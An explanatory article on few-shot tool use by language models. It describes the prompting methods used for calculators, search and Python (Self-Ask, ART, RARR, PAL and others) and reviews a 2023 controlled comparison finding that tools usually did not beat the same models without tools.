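# Can language models learn to use external tools from a few examples?

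## What does it mean to teach a language model a tool with a few examples?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text. On its own it cannot check a clock or open a web page, and the models of the early 2020s often got long multiplications wrong. Tool use is a way around these limits. The model writes a short request in an agreed format, and other software runs the requested program, such as a calculator or a search engine. The software then adds the program's output to the text, and the model continues from there.

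An easy way to teach a language model a tool became popular in the early 2020s. People put a few worked examples in the prompt and expected the model to use the tool on new questions. This worked less well than they hoped. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu et al., 2023) found that models prompted this way usually did no better than the same models without tools. To make sense of that result, we need to know what a model can learn from examples and what "without tools" means.

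### Predicting text, and learning from a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the text is complete.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In the main stage of training, developers feed the model existing text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. For example, the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained the largest of its six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text.

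A prompt is the text a language model is given before it starts to write. Every prediction depends on the prompt, so a model with the same weights behaves differently when the prompt changes. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a general method on this fact in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a few demonstrations of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case to complete. This is called few-shot prompting, while zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. The demonstrations don't change the weights, so they affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of examples.

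Researchers call this in-context learning, though "learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition and describes the examples as activating knowledge from pre-training.

A recent experiment suggests that the answer differs from model to model. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that define endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows three of the four combinations, including *zud-or-um* for one big *zud*, and the model must then give the form for many big *wugs*. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. Of the 17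 models tested, six put at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on the copy, eight put at least 70% on the correct form, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which models copied, since one with 12 billion weights did and one with 1.7 billion did not.

That experiment didn't involve tools, but the same concern applies to tool use. A model might copy only the form of a demonstrated search query and write a similar-looking query for a question that needs a different one.

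### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a prompt contains one demonstration. A bakery fills 16 trays with 35 rolls each, and the worked answer reads `The bakery has [Calculator(16 * 35) → 560] 560 rolls.` A new question follows. A theatre has 37 rows of 48 seats and has sold 219 tickets. How many seats are left?

1. The model begins its answer and writes `The theatre has [Calculator(37 * 48) →`. These are tokens like any others. They are probable here because the demonstration contains the same pattern.
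2. The surrounding software detects the arrow and stops the generation. It reads off the name of the tool and the argument, `37 * 48`, and runs the calculator.
3. The software inserts the output, `1776]`, into the text after the arrow.
4. The model continues from the longer text: `1776 seats. That leaves [Calculator(1776 - 219) →`. The software stops it again and inserts 1557, and the model finishes the sentence.

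*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used an arrow in this way. Other systems use different punctuation. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an early format in which a closing tag halted the model, and the developer's code ran the function and passed back the result. Today's commercial models usually return a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the developer's program sends the output back in a further message. The division of labour is the same, in that "the model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*).

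If nobody stops the model at the arrow, it keeps predicting and writes a number itself. Whether it writes 1776 or 1716, the number looks equally like a calculator's output. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) intervened at this point. Whenever their models wrote a well-formed sum followed by an equals sign, a calculator overwrote the next tokens. The calculator only replaced the model's guess with a computed value.

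The calculator also has no access to the question. If the model had written `37 + 48`, the calculator would have returned 85, which is the correct sum but doesn't answer the question.

### What counts as a tool

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model, where the model writes the calls and their arguments. The program must take an input and return an output, but it can work in any way internally. For example, a translation tool may itself be a neural network.

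The requirement that the model write the call excludes some methods in the 2023 tests, which ran a search on each step of the model's reasoning whether or not the model had written a call for one. Jacovi and colleagues still counted these methods as tool use.

Wang and colleagues sort tools by what they do. Perception tools, such as clocks and weather services, collect information from the environment. Action tools change something in the environment, for example by posting a message on a website. Computation tools work out a result, and Wang and colleagues count translators among them as well as calculators. A tool can belong to several groups. A search engine, for example, computes which documents match a query and fetches them from the web.

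Another of their distinctions matters more here. A tool may *extend* a model by supplying something it lacks altogether, or merely *facilitate* a task it can already do to some degree. A model's weights don't contain the current time, so a clock extends it. A calculator mostly facilitates, because a model can often do the sum itself. Search can do either. It extends the model when the question is about this morning's news, and facilitates when the question is about the capital of France.

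When a tool extends a model by supplying something the task requires, comparing results with and without it is nearly pointless, because the model is bound to score far lower without the tool. Wang and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that researchers build around particular web services. The comparison is informative when the model has a fair chance on its own. This was largely true of the 2023 tests, which used a calculator for school arithmetic and Google search for general-knowledge questions.

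### Three things that "learning a tool" can mean

People say that a model has learned to use a tool in three quite different situations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Teaching a language model a tool with a few examples can mean showing it the tool in the prompt, without changing the model itself. The model has not been trained to make tool calls. This approach is convenient because a developer can invent or alter a tool without any further training, as Jacovi (2024) explains in *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*. The model does already have some relevant knowledge, however. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidTool* that the knowledge behind tool use is scattered through manuals, software documentation and code, and ordinary training text contains plenty of all three.

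A developer can also train a model on particular tools. Cobbe and colleagues did this with a calculator, by inserting marked-up calculations into the solutions on which they fine-tuned GPT-3. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, on text containing calls to five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. After that, the model needed no demonstrations in its prompt. However, Jacovi and colleagues note that such methods cover only the tools that appear in training.

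The remaining option is to train a model on tool use in general and then give it a tool it has not seen before. The training data cover many tools, in the hope that the model learns the skills they share, such as reading a description, filling in the arguments and using the output. Jiang and colleagues assembled 20.3 billion tokens of such data. They ran one of their tests on live servers for tasks such as finance and web browsing to see how far the training carried over to unfamiliar tools. In *K2-Horizon*, training on recordings of models using tools begins well before the final stage, and one part of the later reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) focuses on tool use.

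Most current commercial models are of this last kind. A developer who connects a new tool supplies a tool description, which formally states what the tool does and which arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software then places this description in the prompt "in a syntax the model has been trained on". The model is therefore familiar with the form of the description even if the tool is new to it, and this familiarity seems to matter. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* warns that its advice may not hold for developers who describe their tools in ordinary prose instead.

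In real products, a model may already have been trained on some of the tools it uses. Anthropic trains Claude on the exact descriptions of a few common tools, such as one for running shell commands, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom equivalents. But the company says that the vast majority of tool calls go to tools that developers define.

The 2023 tests gave unchanged models demonstrations in the prompt. It would be a mistake to judge a 2026 product by those results, or to cite its fluency as proof that a few examples are enough.

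### With and without

A fair test of tool use compares it with a strong method that uses no tools, usually chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after demonstrations that gave only final answers. After demonstrations that spelled out the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On a standard set of school word problems, adding the steps to the demonstrations more than doubled the largest models' scores.

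Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers from one model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. A calculator could have corrected some of the first group but done little for the second, since a model that has misread the problem will enter the wrong sum.

A no-tool baseline is the same model answering the same questions without any tool being run. An experimenter can ask for a chain of thought, or keep the tool demonstrations in the prompt and switch off the calculator, so that the model fills in the number after the arrow itself. The second version isolates the value of the calculator's real output, because the model still breaks the problem into the same kind of steps, but it also ties the model to a format designed for a tool that is no longer there.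 Jacovi and colleagues therefore ran both versions, and neither was consistently stronger. An experimenter should not compare a tool prompt full of worked steps with a prompt that asks for a bare answer, because any benefit from the steps would be attributed to the calculator.

The question of whether a few examples can teach a model a tool now comes down to a subtraction:

*gain = accuracy with the tool − accuracy of the same model without it*

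The gain from a tool is the net change in accuracy, (*f* − *b*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions, *f* is the number the model gets right only with the tool, and *b* is the number it gets right only without it. If, in a test of 500 questions, *f* is 60 and *b* is 55, the gain is one percentage point, with a standard error of about two. The experimenter would have to report no detectable improvement, even though the tool changed the outcome on 115 questions.

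## How do the few-shot methods work, and what gains did their authors report?

In 2022 and 2023, several groups published ways to give a model a tool through its prompt, without changing the model itself, and almost all of them reported that the tool helped. Their gains are hard to compare because the groups used different models, tools and baselines. Some measured the gain over ordinary chain of thought, while others measured it over their own tool format with the tool switched off.

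The two-part question "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" shows how the methods differ. The architect was Jørn Utzon, who was born in Denmark. A model working from memory could easily name Eero Saarinen instead, who sat on the jury that picked Utzon's design, and answer Finland.

### Calling a tool in the middle of an answer

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Self-Ask in 2022. Its demonstrations show a model breaking a hard question into simpler ones, each of which goes to a search engine. The Opera House question would run like this:

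1. The model writes that it needs follow-up questions, and then `Follow up: Who designed the Sydney Opera House?`
2. The software sends this question to the search engine and inserts the result as `Intermediate answer: Jørn Utzon`.
3. The model writes `Follow up: Where was Jørn Utzon born?` and the software searches again.
4. With both results in the text, the model writes `So the final answer is: Denmark`.

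The second query contains a name that is not in the original question, so the model can write that query only after the first search. Press and colleagues wanted to address a weakness in GPT-3. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), they found that the model could often answer each sub-question but still get the full question wrong, and that this gap did not shrink in larger versions.

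Press and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with Google search. The survey reports an improvement of a few percentage points over chain of thought on three sets of multi-step questions. Some of that gain could come from splitting up the questions, which may help a model reason better whether the model or the search engine answers the parts. Press and colleagues also ran their prompt without the search engine, so the model answered its own follow-up questions.

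*ART* (Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023) puts the tool's name in square brackets, which lets the model choose between tools. For example, the model might write `Q1: [search] Who designed the Sydney Opera House?` The call then works like the calculator calls in the theatre example. Other bracketed names are used to generate Python code or run it. The examples come from a library of worked solutions to 15 tasks. For a new task, the software selects three related tasks from the library and copies two solutions of each into the prompt, so the model sees tools used on similar tasks but not on the new one.

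With text-davinci-002, tools added 12.3 percentage points on average across new tasks, compared with the same format with the tools off. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published with their calculator experiments, the score was 71.0% with tools and 53.4% without. (GSM8K was in the library, so here the prompt did include solutions to the task itself.)

Most of this gain came from code. On the new tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, tools added 23.1 points in arithmetic and only 5.9 in search. However, the arithmetic gain also includes whatever Codex contributed, because this second model, which OpenAI had trained on code, wrote the Python when the tools were on, while text-davinci-002 did everything itself when they were off.

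Paranjape and colleagues also reported an average lead of more than 22 points over an automatic form of chain of thought, which uses the model's own earlier reasoning as demonstrations. That baseline was weak, scoring 27% on StrategyQA, where random guessing on the yes-or-no questions would get about half right. On GSM8K it scored 22.0%, whereas Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, report 46.9% for text-davinci-002 with ordinary chain of thought.

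### Searching without being asked

A model can benefit from a search engine without writing any calls. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) had the surrounding software control the searches. The software first searches with the whole question and adds the paragraphs it finds to the prompt. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, such as "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House." The software searches with that sentence, which brings in paragraphs about Utzon, and prompts the model for another. This continues until the model states an answer or has taken eight steps. The model then receives everything collected and answers the question afresh.

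The demonstrations don't have to show what a good query looks like, but the software searches for whatever the model has just written. If the first sentence names Saarinen, the next search may well return paragraphs about Saarinen.

The model was code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, and the tool was a keyword search over Wikipedia paragraphs. The baseline was the same model using chain of thought without search, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of the period. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.

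| Question set | No search | One search | Search at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

On three of the four datasets, searching at each step produced better answers than searching once, and both did better than relying on the model's memory. On IIRC, searching at each step found far more of the relevant paragraphs than searching once, but the answers did not improve. Khot and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned the facts in training.

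However, the search was easier than searching the web. For 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, the researchers built the collection from the paragraphs that came with the questions, so it always contained the necessary evidence. The MuSiQue collection held only 139,416 paragraphs. HotpotQA is the better test because its collection had over five million paragraphs, and the gain there was still 13.2 points.

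### Repairing an answer afterwards

Another approach lets the model answer first and brings in the tool to correct it. Suppose the model has written: "Eero Saarinen designed the Sydney Opera House. Saarinen was born in Finland. So the answer is Finland." Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, would process this text as follows:

1. From six demonstrations, the model has learned to write questions that cover the claims in a passage. It asks who designed the Opera House and where Saarinen was born.
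2. The software puts each question to Google and keeps the passage that fits it best.
3. The model compares each passage with the text. It finds a conflict over the architect and none over Saarinen's birthplace.
4. The model edits the text to remove the conflict, changing as little as possible.

The corrected text could then read: "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. Saarinen was born in Finland. So the answer is Finland." Both factual sentences are now true, but the answer is still wrong. Gao and colleagues found this problem in a question about whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. Their system corrected the number of fingers on his hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand was enough.

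The researchers used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and compared the edited text with the original. They mainly wanted to improve attribution, the share of sentences that human raters could trace to the retrieved evidence. Attribution rose from 35.4% to 43.4% on answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 24.5% to 31.5% on reasoning for StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a sentence can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. The researchers also checked the answers and found that accuracy rose by about 5% on Natural Questions and fell slightly on StrategyQA.

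Jacovi and colleagues devised a lighter method, Check & Fix, which intervenes earlier. The model writes a single step, and the software uses that step as a search query. The model then judges whether the results contradict the step. If they do, it replaces the step before writing the next one. In the Opera House example, the model would replace Saarinen's name with Utzon's before writing anything about a birthplace, so the next sentence could be about Utzon. The method also works with a calculator. The software runs any sum it finds in a step, and the model checks its own figure against the result. Jacovi and colleagues introduced Check & Fix in the same paper as their controlled comparison, so it had no earlier record of success.

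### When the baseline has to use the tool's format

A baseline that keeps the tool's prompt but disables the tool can make the tool look more useful than it is. If the prompt format lowers the model's performance, a tool that recovers only part of that loss will still look like an improvement.

Jacovi and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by testing Flan-PaLM-62B, a smaller relative of PaLM, on MuSiQue with prompts containing three, five and seven demonstrations. In the Self-Ask format, its average F1 score was 6.7 without a search engine and 13.8 with Google search. Search roughly doubled the score in that comparison, but the same model scored 23.8 with ordinary chain of thought and no search.

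A likely reason is that Self-Ask demonstrations show questions whose answers come from outside the model. Without the search engine, the model has to answer those questions itself, and a bad answer to the first leads to a bad answer to the second. But this varies between models. GPT-3 scored nearly the same in the Self-Ask format without search (28.6) as with chain of thought (29.0). Paranjape and colleagues found that their format without tools did far better than automatic chain of thought, though that was a weak baseline. The only safe way to measure the gain from tools is to run both the format without tools and chain of thought, then subtract the better score from the score with tools.

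### Writing a program instead

A calculator does one sum at a time. In November 2022, two groups had the model write a whole program instead. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, prompted it with word problems whose solutions were short pieces of Python. For the theatre with 37 rows of 48 seats and 219 tickets sold, the model might write:

```
rows = 37
seats_per_row = 48
tickets_sold = 219
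answer = rows * seats_per_row - tickets_sold
```

An interpreter, the software that runs Python, then computes the final answer, 1557. The model doesn't have to read or use the result. With a calculator, it had to copy the 1776 from the first call correctly into the second.

Gao and colleagues reported 72.0% accuracy on GSM8K using code-davinci-002 and a Python interpreter, compared with 65.6% for ordinary chain of thought with the same model. The gain was larger on some other tasks, such as counting the objects of a given kind in a list, where accuracy rose from 73.0% to 96.7%.

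The gap was even larger when the arithmetic was harder. The researchers altered GSM8K by replacing one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell below 25%, while the programs still solved over 60% of the problems. To see why, the researchers read 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers to the original and altered problems. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that the model usually understood the altered problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

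They also asked the model to write the code and then work out its result without an interpreter, and it scored 23.2% on GSM8K. This showed that the interpreter mattered, but it would have been a poor baseline, because the gain would have been almost 49 points rather than 6.4.

Chen and colleagues developed a very similar method, Program of Thoughts, and got very similar results. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 71.6% with programs and 63.1% with chain of thought. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the chain of thought raised the score only to 65.4%. Gao and colleagues got 65.6% from the same model with chain of thought alone, so a gain of two or three points is within the range by which two groups' baselines can differ.

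The gap also narrowed when Chen and colleagues drew 40 answers to each problem and took the most common one. Chain of thought then reached 78.0% and programs 80.0%. Programs still did better with a stronger model, GPT-4, which scored 92.0% with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances that often involve very large numbers, GPT-4 scored 58.2% with chain of thought and 74.0% with programs.

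### Why programs worked best

Having the model write programs is the strongest success of the few-shot methods. With a real interpreter running the programs, this approach beat ordinary chain of thought on the same model by more than a couple of points. One reason is that the interpreter only has to execute the program, which it does without mistakes. The model still reads the problem, decides which quantities matter and works out how they relate. A search engine is much less reliable, because a sensible query can return a useless passage, and the model then has to recognize that the passage is useless.

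The other reason is that the models could already program. Their training data contained a lot of code, and Gao and colleagues point out that models trained on Python are much easier to find than models trained on more specialised languages. The method worked poorly when models lacked this skill. On GSM8K, chain of thought did better than programs with text-davinci-001, which was poor at writing code, but programs did better with its successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Chen and colleagues tried an open model with 16 billion weights, and its programs solved only 12.7% of the problems.

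If prior skill matters this much, the model may not learn much from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues' method still solved 57.0% of GSM8K with a written instruction and no demonstrations. Adding demonstrations improved the result, but the model already had much of the ability without them.

The wording of the code mattered too. Gao and colleagues removed the comments from their demonstrations and replaced the variable names with random characters. The model's programs then did worse than chain of thought on two of their tests, one about coloured objects and one about dates. An interpreter runs `a = 37` exactly as it runs `rows = 37`, so the model must have written worse programs. Names that describe the quantities seem to help the model keep track of the problem.

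### Eighteen tools

In *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT with a wider range of tools than search engines, calculators and Python. The 18 tools included maps, recipe search and slide-making software. Their few-shot prompts described each tool and gave examples of its use. They concluded that the models did consistently better with these prompts than without tools.

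They could compare results with and without the tool for only six of the tools. For many of the others, such as slide-making, a model can't do the task at all without the tool. The table gives scores in per cent, first without the tool and then with few-shot use of it.

| Tool | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49.1 → 54.0 | 38.2 → 45.5 |
| Calculator | 85.3 → 92.5 | 91.7 → 92.5 |
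| Table processing | 54.8 → 85.2 | 60.9 → 92.2 |
| Search engine | 50.0 → 66.7 | 50.0 → 63.3 |
| Wikipedia | 33.5 → 35.5 | 34.5 → 19.0 |
| Chemical properties | 35.0 → 73.5 | 46.5 → 81.0 |

Using the tool gave the better score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so "consistently" is nearly right. The exception was ChatGPT with Wikipedia, which lost almost half its score. Several of the gains are slight. The calculator helped ChatGPT solve about two more problems out of 266. The search engine was tested on 30 questions about recent news, and it helped one model answer five more correctly and the other four more.

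The gains for tables and chemical properties are too large to be due to chance, but they are harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues wrote these test questions themselves, and for questions they wrote, they generally had people judge whether the model had made the right calls and reached a reasonable result. A model without tools makes no calls, so it can't be judged by the same standard. A chemical database would also be expected to help with chemical properties that a model never memorised.

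Success rates varied just as widely among the tools that had no baseline. Both models succeeded on 99% of the weather questions. With knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, text-davinci-003 scored 46.9% and ChatGPT 14.1%. On a simulated shopping site, where the model had to find and buy a product that met a customer's requirements, they scored 37.1% and 35.9%. Both had scored slightly higher on the shopping task with the description alone, without examples.

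Qin and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples can't easily convey how to use such tools, and they single out those that require the model to write code as an argument. PAL succeeded with code written in Python. The knowledge graph tool takes queries in SPARQL, a specialised language that is much less common. Even a model that knew SPARQL would have to look up the database's own identifiers for Utzon and for "place of birth" before it could write a valid query to find out where he was born.

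## Do few-shot tools beat the same model without tools in a fair comparison?

Few-shot tools usually did not beat the same model without tools in 2023 tests by Jacovi and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University and Google. They ran 342 experiments with four models and four sets of questions. In 10 of the 16 pairings of a model with a question set, the best method used no tool. This count is only a rough guide, because several of the margins are tiny and one of the ten results barely counts. Even so, most of the large gains reported in earlier papers did not reappear.

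### Five ways to get a misleading comparison

Jacovi and colleagues began with the earlier research and picked out five habits that could mislead:

1. Changing the tool along with the method. If one group tests its prompt with Google and another tests a different prompt with a Wikipedia search, nobody can tell whether the prompt or the search engine made the difference.
2. Forcing the baseline into the tool's format. The best way to solve a problem without a tool may look nothing like the best way to solve it with one.
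3. Testing one model. A method that suits one model may fail with another that had different training data.
4. Testing one prompt. Scores depend on which demonstrations the prompt contains. Some published demonstrations are also so common on the internet that models have probably seen them in training.
5. Ignoring the cost. A method that calls the model ten times should have something to show for it.

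Their own experiments used the same two tools throughout, Google search for knowledge questions and a calculator for arithmetic. They tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and three Google models, which were Flan-UL2 with 20 billion weights and two sizes of Flan-PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion. Google had fine-tuned the "Flan" models on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions.

Of the four question sets, StrategyQA and MuSiQue test knowledge, while GSM8K and DROP test arithmetic. DROP asks about numbers in a passage. For example, one passage gives a county's 15,416 households and 11,068 families, and the question asks how many there are altogether. Most experiments used 500 questions, but those with GPT-3 used 250 to save money, and StrategyQA had only 229.

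The five methods were Self-Ask, inline calls in square brackets, a search on every reasoning step, RARR and Check & Fix. Only inline calls and Check & Fix also work with a calculator. Self-Ask and inline calls each had an additional variant in which the model first condensed each search result into a short answer. The three no-tool baselines were ordinary chain of thought and the Self-Ask and inline prompts with the tool switched off.

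The researchers took eight questions from each training set and wrote new solutions in every format, 184 demonstrations in all, because the models might have memorised existing ones. They then drew prompts with three, five and seven demonstrations from each set of eight. If a tool call failed, for instance because of a badly formed sum, the model supplied the output itself and continued.

### The scores

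The table compares the best no-tool baseline with the best tool method for each model and question set. The scores are averages over the three prompts, and bold type shows where a tool method scored higher.

| Model | StrategyQA | MuSiQue | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 75.0 → 72.2 | 29.2 → **34.3** | 58.4 → **58.7** | 61.1 → 56.0 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 70.6 → 66.1 | 15.9 → 14.8 | 20.2 → **26.3** | 4.2 → no score |
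| Flan-PaLM-62B | 78.5 → 77.1 | 23.8 → **26.0** | 48.2 → **48.3** | 62.8 → 59.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.1 → 80.8 | 33.4 → **35.7** | 71.2 → 69.7 | 75.9 → 75.3 |

One of the ten no-tool wins should not count, which leaves nine out of 15. Jacovi and colleagues list the inline baseline as the best method for Flan-UL2 on DROP, but its average there was only 4.2, and their appendix gives no score for any tool method. They explain that the model could not do the task, probably because each example is so long.

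Tools won for three of the four models on both MuSiQue and GSM8K, but never won on StrategyQA or DROP.

Ten of the 15 usable differences are also small, at less than three percentage points. A score of 70% has a standard error of about two points on 500 questions and nearly three on 250. Averaging over three prompts reduces this error a little, but less than three separate tests would, because all three prompts use the same questions.

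So the results can't rule out a gain of a point or two from any particular tool, but they are much better evidence against large gains. Paranjape and colleagues reported a jump from 53.4% to 71.0% on GSM8K with tools switched on, and the table shows no difference of that size.

The table also favors tools in one respect. For Flan-PaLM-540B on the knowledge questions, it compares the best of 11 versions of the tool methods with the best of three baselines. A larger set of versions is more likely to include one that does well by luck.

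### A calculator that lowered the score

Using inline prompts with three, five and seven demonstrations, Flan-PaLM-540B scored 69.8%, 72.6% and 71.2% on GSM8K without the calculator running. With the calculator running, the same prompts gave 61.4%, 61.8% and 70.6%, which are drops of 8.4, 10.8 and 0.6 points.

Correct arithmetic could make answers worse, possibly because a model can recover from a badly written sum and a calculator can't. In the theatre example, a model that carelessly writes `37 + 48` might still predict 1776 after the arrow, because 1776 fits the rest of the problem, whereas a calculator would return 85. This would fit the errors that Jacovi and colleagues sampled, most of which began with a wrong input to the tool.

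The three wins for the calculator on GSM8K look weak. Flan-PaLM-62B scored the same with and without the calculator when given three or five demonstrations. With seven, it got one more question right out of 500 when it used the calculator. GPT-3 got 440 out of 750 questions right with Check & Fix and 438 with chain of thought.

Flan-UL2 is the more interesting case. Here are its GSM8K scores in per cent:

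| Method | 3 demonstrations | 5 demonstrations | 7 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline prompt, calculator off | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Inline prompt, calculator on | 26.6 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| Chain of thought | 7.2 | 27.2 | 26.2 |

With five or seven demonstrations, the model did as well by reasoning in ordinary sentences (chain of thought) as it did with a calculator. The calculator leads on average only because chain of thought collapsed with the three-demonstration prompt. Comparing only the first two rows, which shows a gain of more than 20 points, therefore overstates the calculator's benefit and is an example of the second pitfall.

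In half of the 16 pairings, however, the strongest baseline was the inline prompt without a tool, not chain of thought.

### Search on two kinds of question

On StrategyQA, Flan-PaLM-540B scored between 79.9% and 84.3% with chain of thought and between 71.2% and 73.8% using Self-Ask with Google. The average gap was about ten points. The Self-Ask prompt averaged 75.3% with search switched off, so the format lowered the score by almost seven points and real search results lowered it by another three.

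Self-Ask was one of the weaker methods on this set, so its score understates how well tools did. RARR scored between 80.4% and 81.2% with the same model, slightly behind chain of thought. Before Jacovi and colleagues, the original RARR paper had also reported a slight fall on StrategyQA when search was added, as had another group that tested two similar methods with GPT-3.

A likely explanation is that the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can answer correctly even when its facts are wrong. One question asks whether a woman was Prime Minister directly before or after Stanley Baldwin. Without a tool, GPT-3 wrote that Margaret Thatcher came directly before him and Theresa May directly after him, then concluded that the answer was no. Both claims are false, but the answer is correct and was scored as correct. A search engine could have corrected both facts without raising the score.

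This kind of luck is less likely on MuSiQue, because the model has to name something. A typical question asks which administrative territory contains the place where the radio station KPRM is licensed to broadcast (Hubbard County). Tools did help on these questions. RARR with the top five search results gave Flan-PaLM-540B F1 scores of 36.1, 35.4 and 35.4, compared with 33.1, 33.4 and 33.8 for chain of thought. The lead is modest, about two points on average, but it held for all three prompts. GPT-3 gained more from inline calls with condensed search results, which raised its average by five points over the best baseline. This is the clearest success for search in the study.

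However, the choice of method mattered a great deal. In the original experiments by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, searching at every reasoning step raised code-davinci-002's score on MuSiQue from 25.2 to 36.5. But a version of the same method averaged only 21.8 with Flan-PaLM-540B and Google, more than 11 points below chain of thought.

This is not a clean comparison, because both the models and the searches differ. Trivedi and colleagues searched a small collection that always contained the evidence, while the 2023 test used Google, which searches the whole web, and showed the model only the top result. Some of the gain in the original experiment probably depended on the easier search.

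### Rare names and large numbers

An average score can hide a benefit that appears only on hard questions. Models are less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones, and they make more mistakes with big numbers, so a tool should help most on those questions.

Jacovi and colleagues tested this idea by sorting the questions by difficulty and comparing the methods at each level. For the knowledge sets, they measured difficulty by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of each person, place or thing in the question and its answer. For the arithmetic sets, they used the size of the numbers.

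Every model did worse on rare names than on common ones, with or without search. Only Flan-UL2 did worse on problems with large numbers. The calculator helped it more on the easier problems, perhaps because it wrote the right calculation more often for those. The results were similar when difficulty was measured by the number of links to a Wikipedia page, or by whether a problem needed multiplication or division as well as simpler operations.

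The result for rare names is more surprising than the result for numbers, and it counts against the view that tools failed only because the models already knew the answers. The result for numbers is weaker evidence, because the "large" numbers in a set like GSM8K may still be easy for a model. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, whereas their own harder version has numbers of up to seven digits.

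Nor did the models simply ignore their tools. They called them in the great majority of cases:

| Method | Share of answers that used the tool |
|---|---|
| Inline | 99.9% |
| Inline, condensed results | 96.1% |
| Check & Fix | 92.9% |
| Self-Ask | 80.4% |
| Self-Ask, condensed results | 72.8% |

Self-Ask comes last because its prompt lets the model answer "No" when it has to write whether follow-up questions are needed. RARR and the search on every step aren't in the table because the software always runs their searches. GPT-3 used tools most often (95.1%) and Flan-PaLM-540B least often (70.9%). A few demonstrations were clearly enough to teach these models to make calls, so the problem must be in what the calls requested or how the models used the results.

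### Why repairing an answer worked better

Writing an answer first and then correcting it with search worked better than searching along the way. On MuSiQue, Flan-PaLM-540B averaged 34.7 with RARR and 32.5 with Check & Fix. Self-Ask, plain inline calls and searching at every step all averaged about 22. Condensing the search results raised inline calls to 32.2, so a large part of the problem may have been long, messy results in the middle of an answer.

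Jacovi and colleagues suggest that models have seen plenty of text in which someone plans a calculation, but little in which someone plans a series of searches. That would explain why repair had no such advantage with a calculator. On GSM8K, Check & Fix did better than inline calls with GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM-540B, but worse with the other two models.

The repair methods may also have done well because they often leave the model's finished answer unchanged, in which case they can't do worse than the model without a tool. For Flan-PaLM-62B on MuSiQue, RARR scored 23.60 with three demonstrations and 23.42 with five, exactly matching the chain-of-thought baseline. RARR's searches and checks seem to have changed nothing that affected the score.

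### What the tools cost

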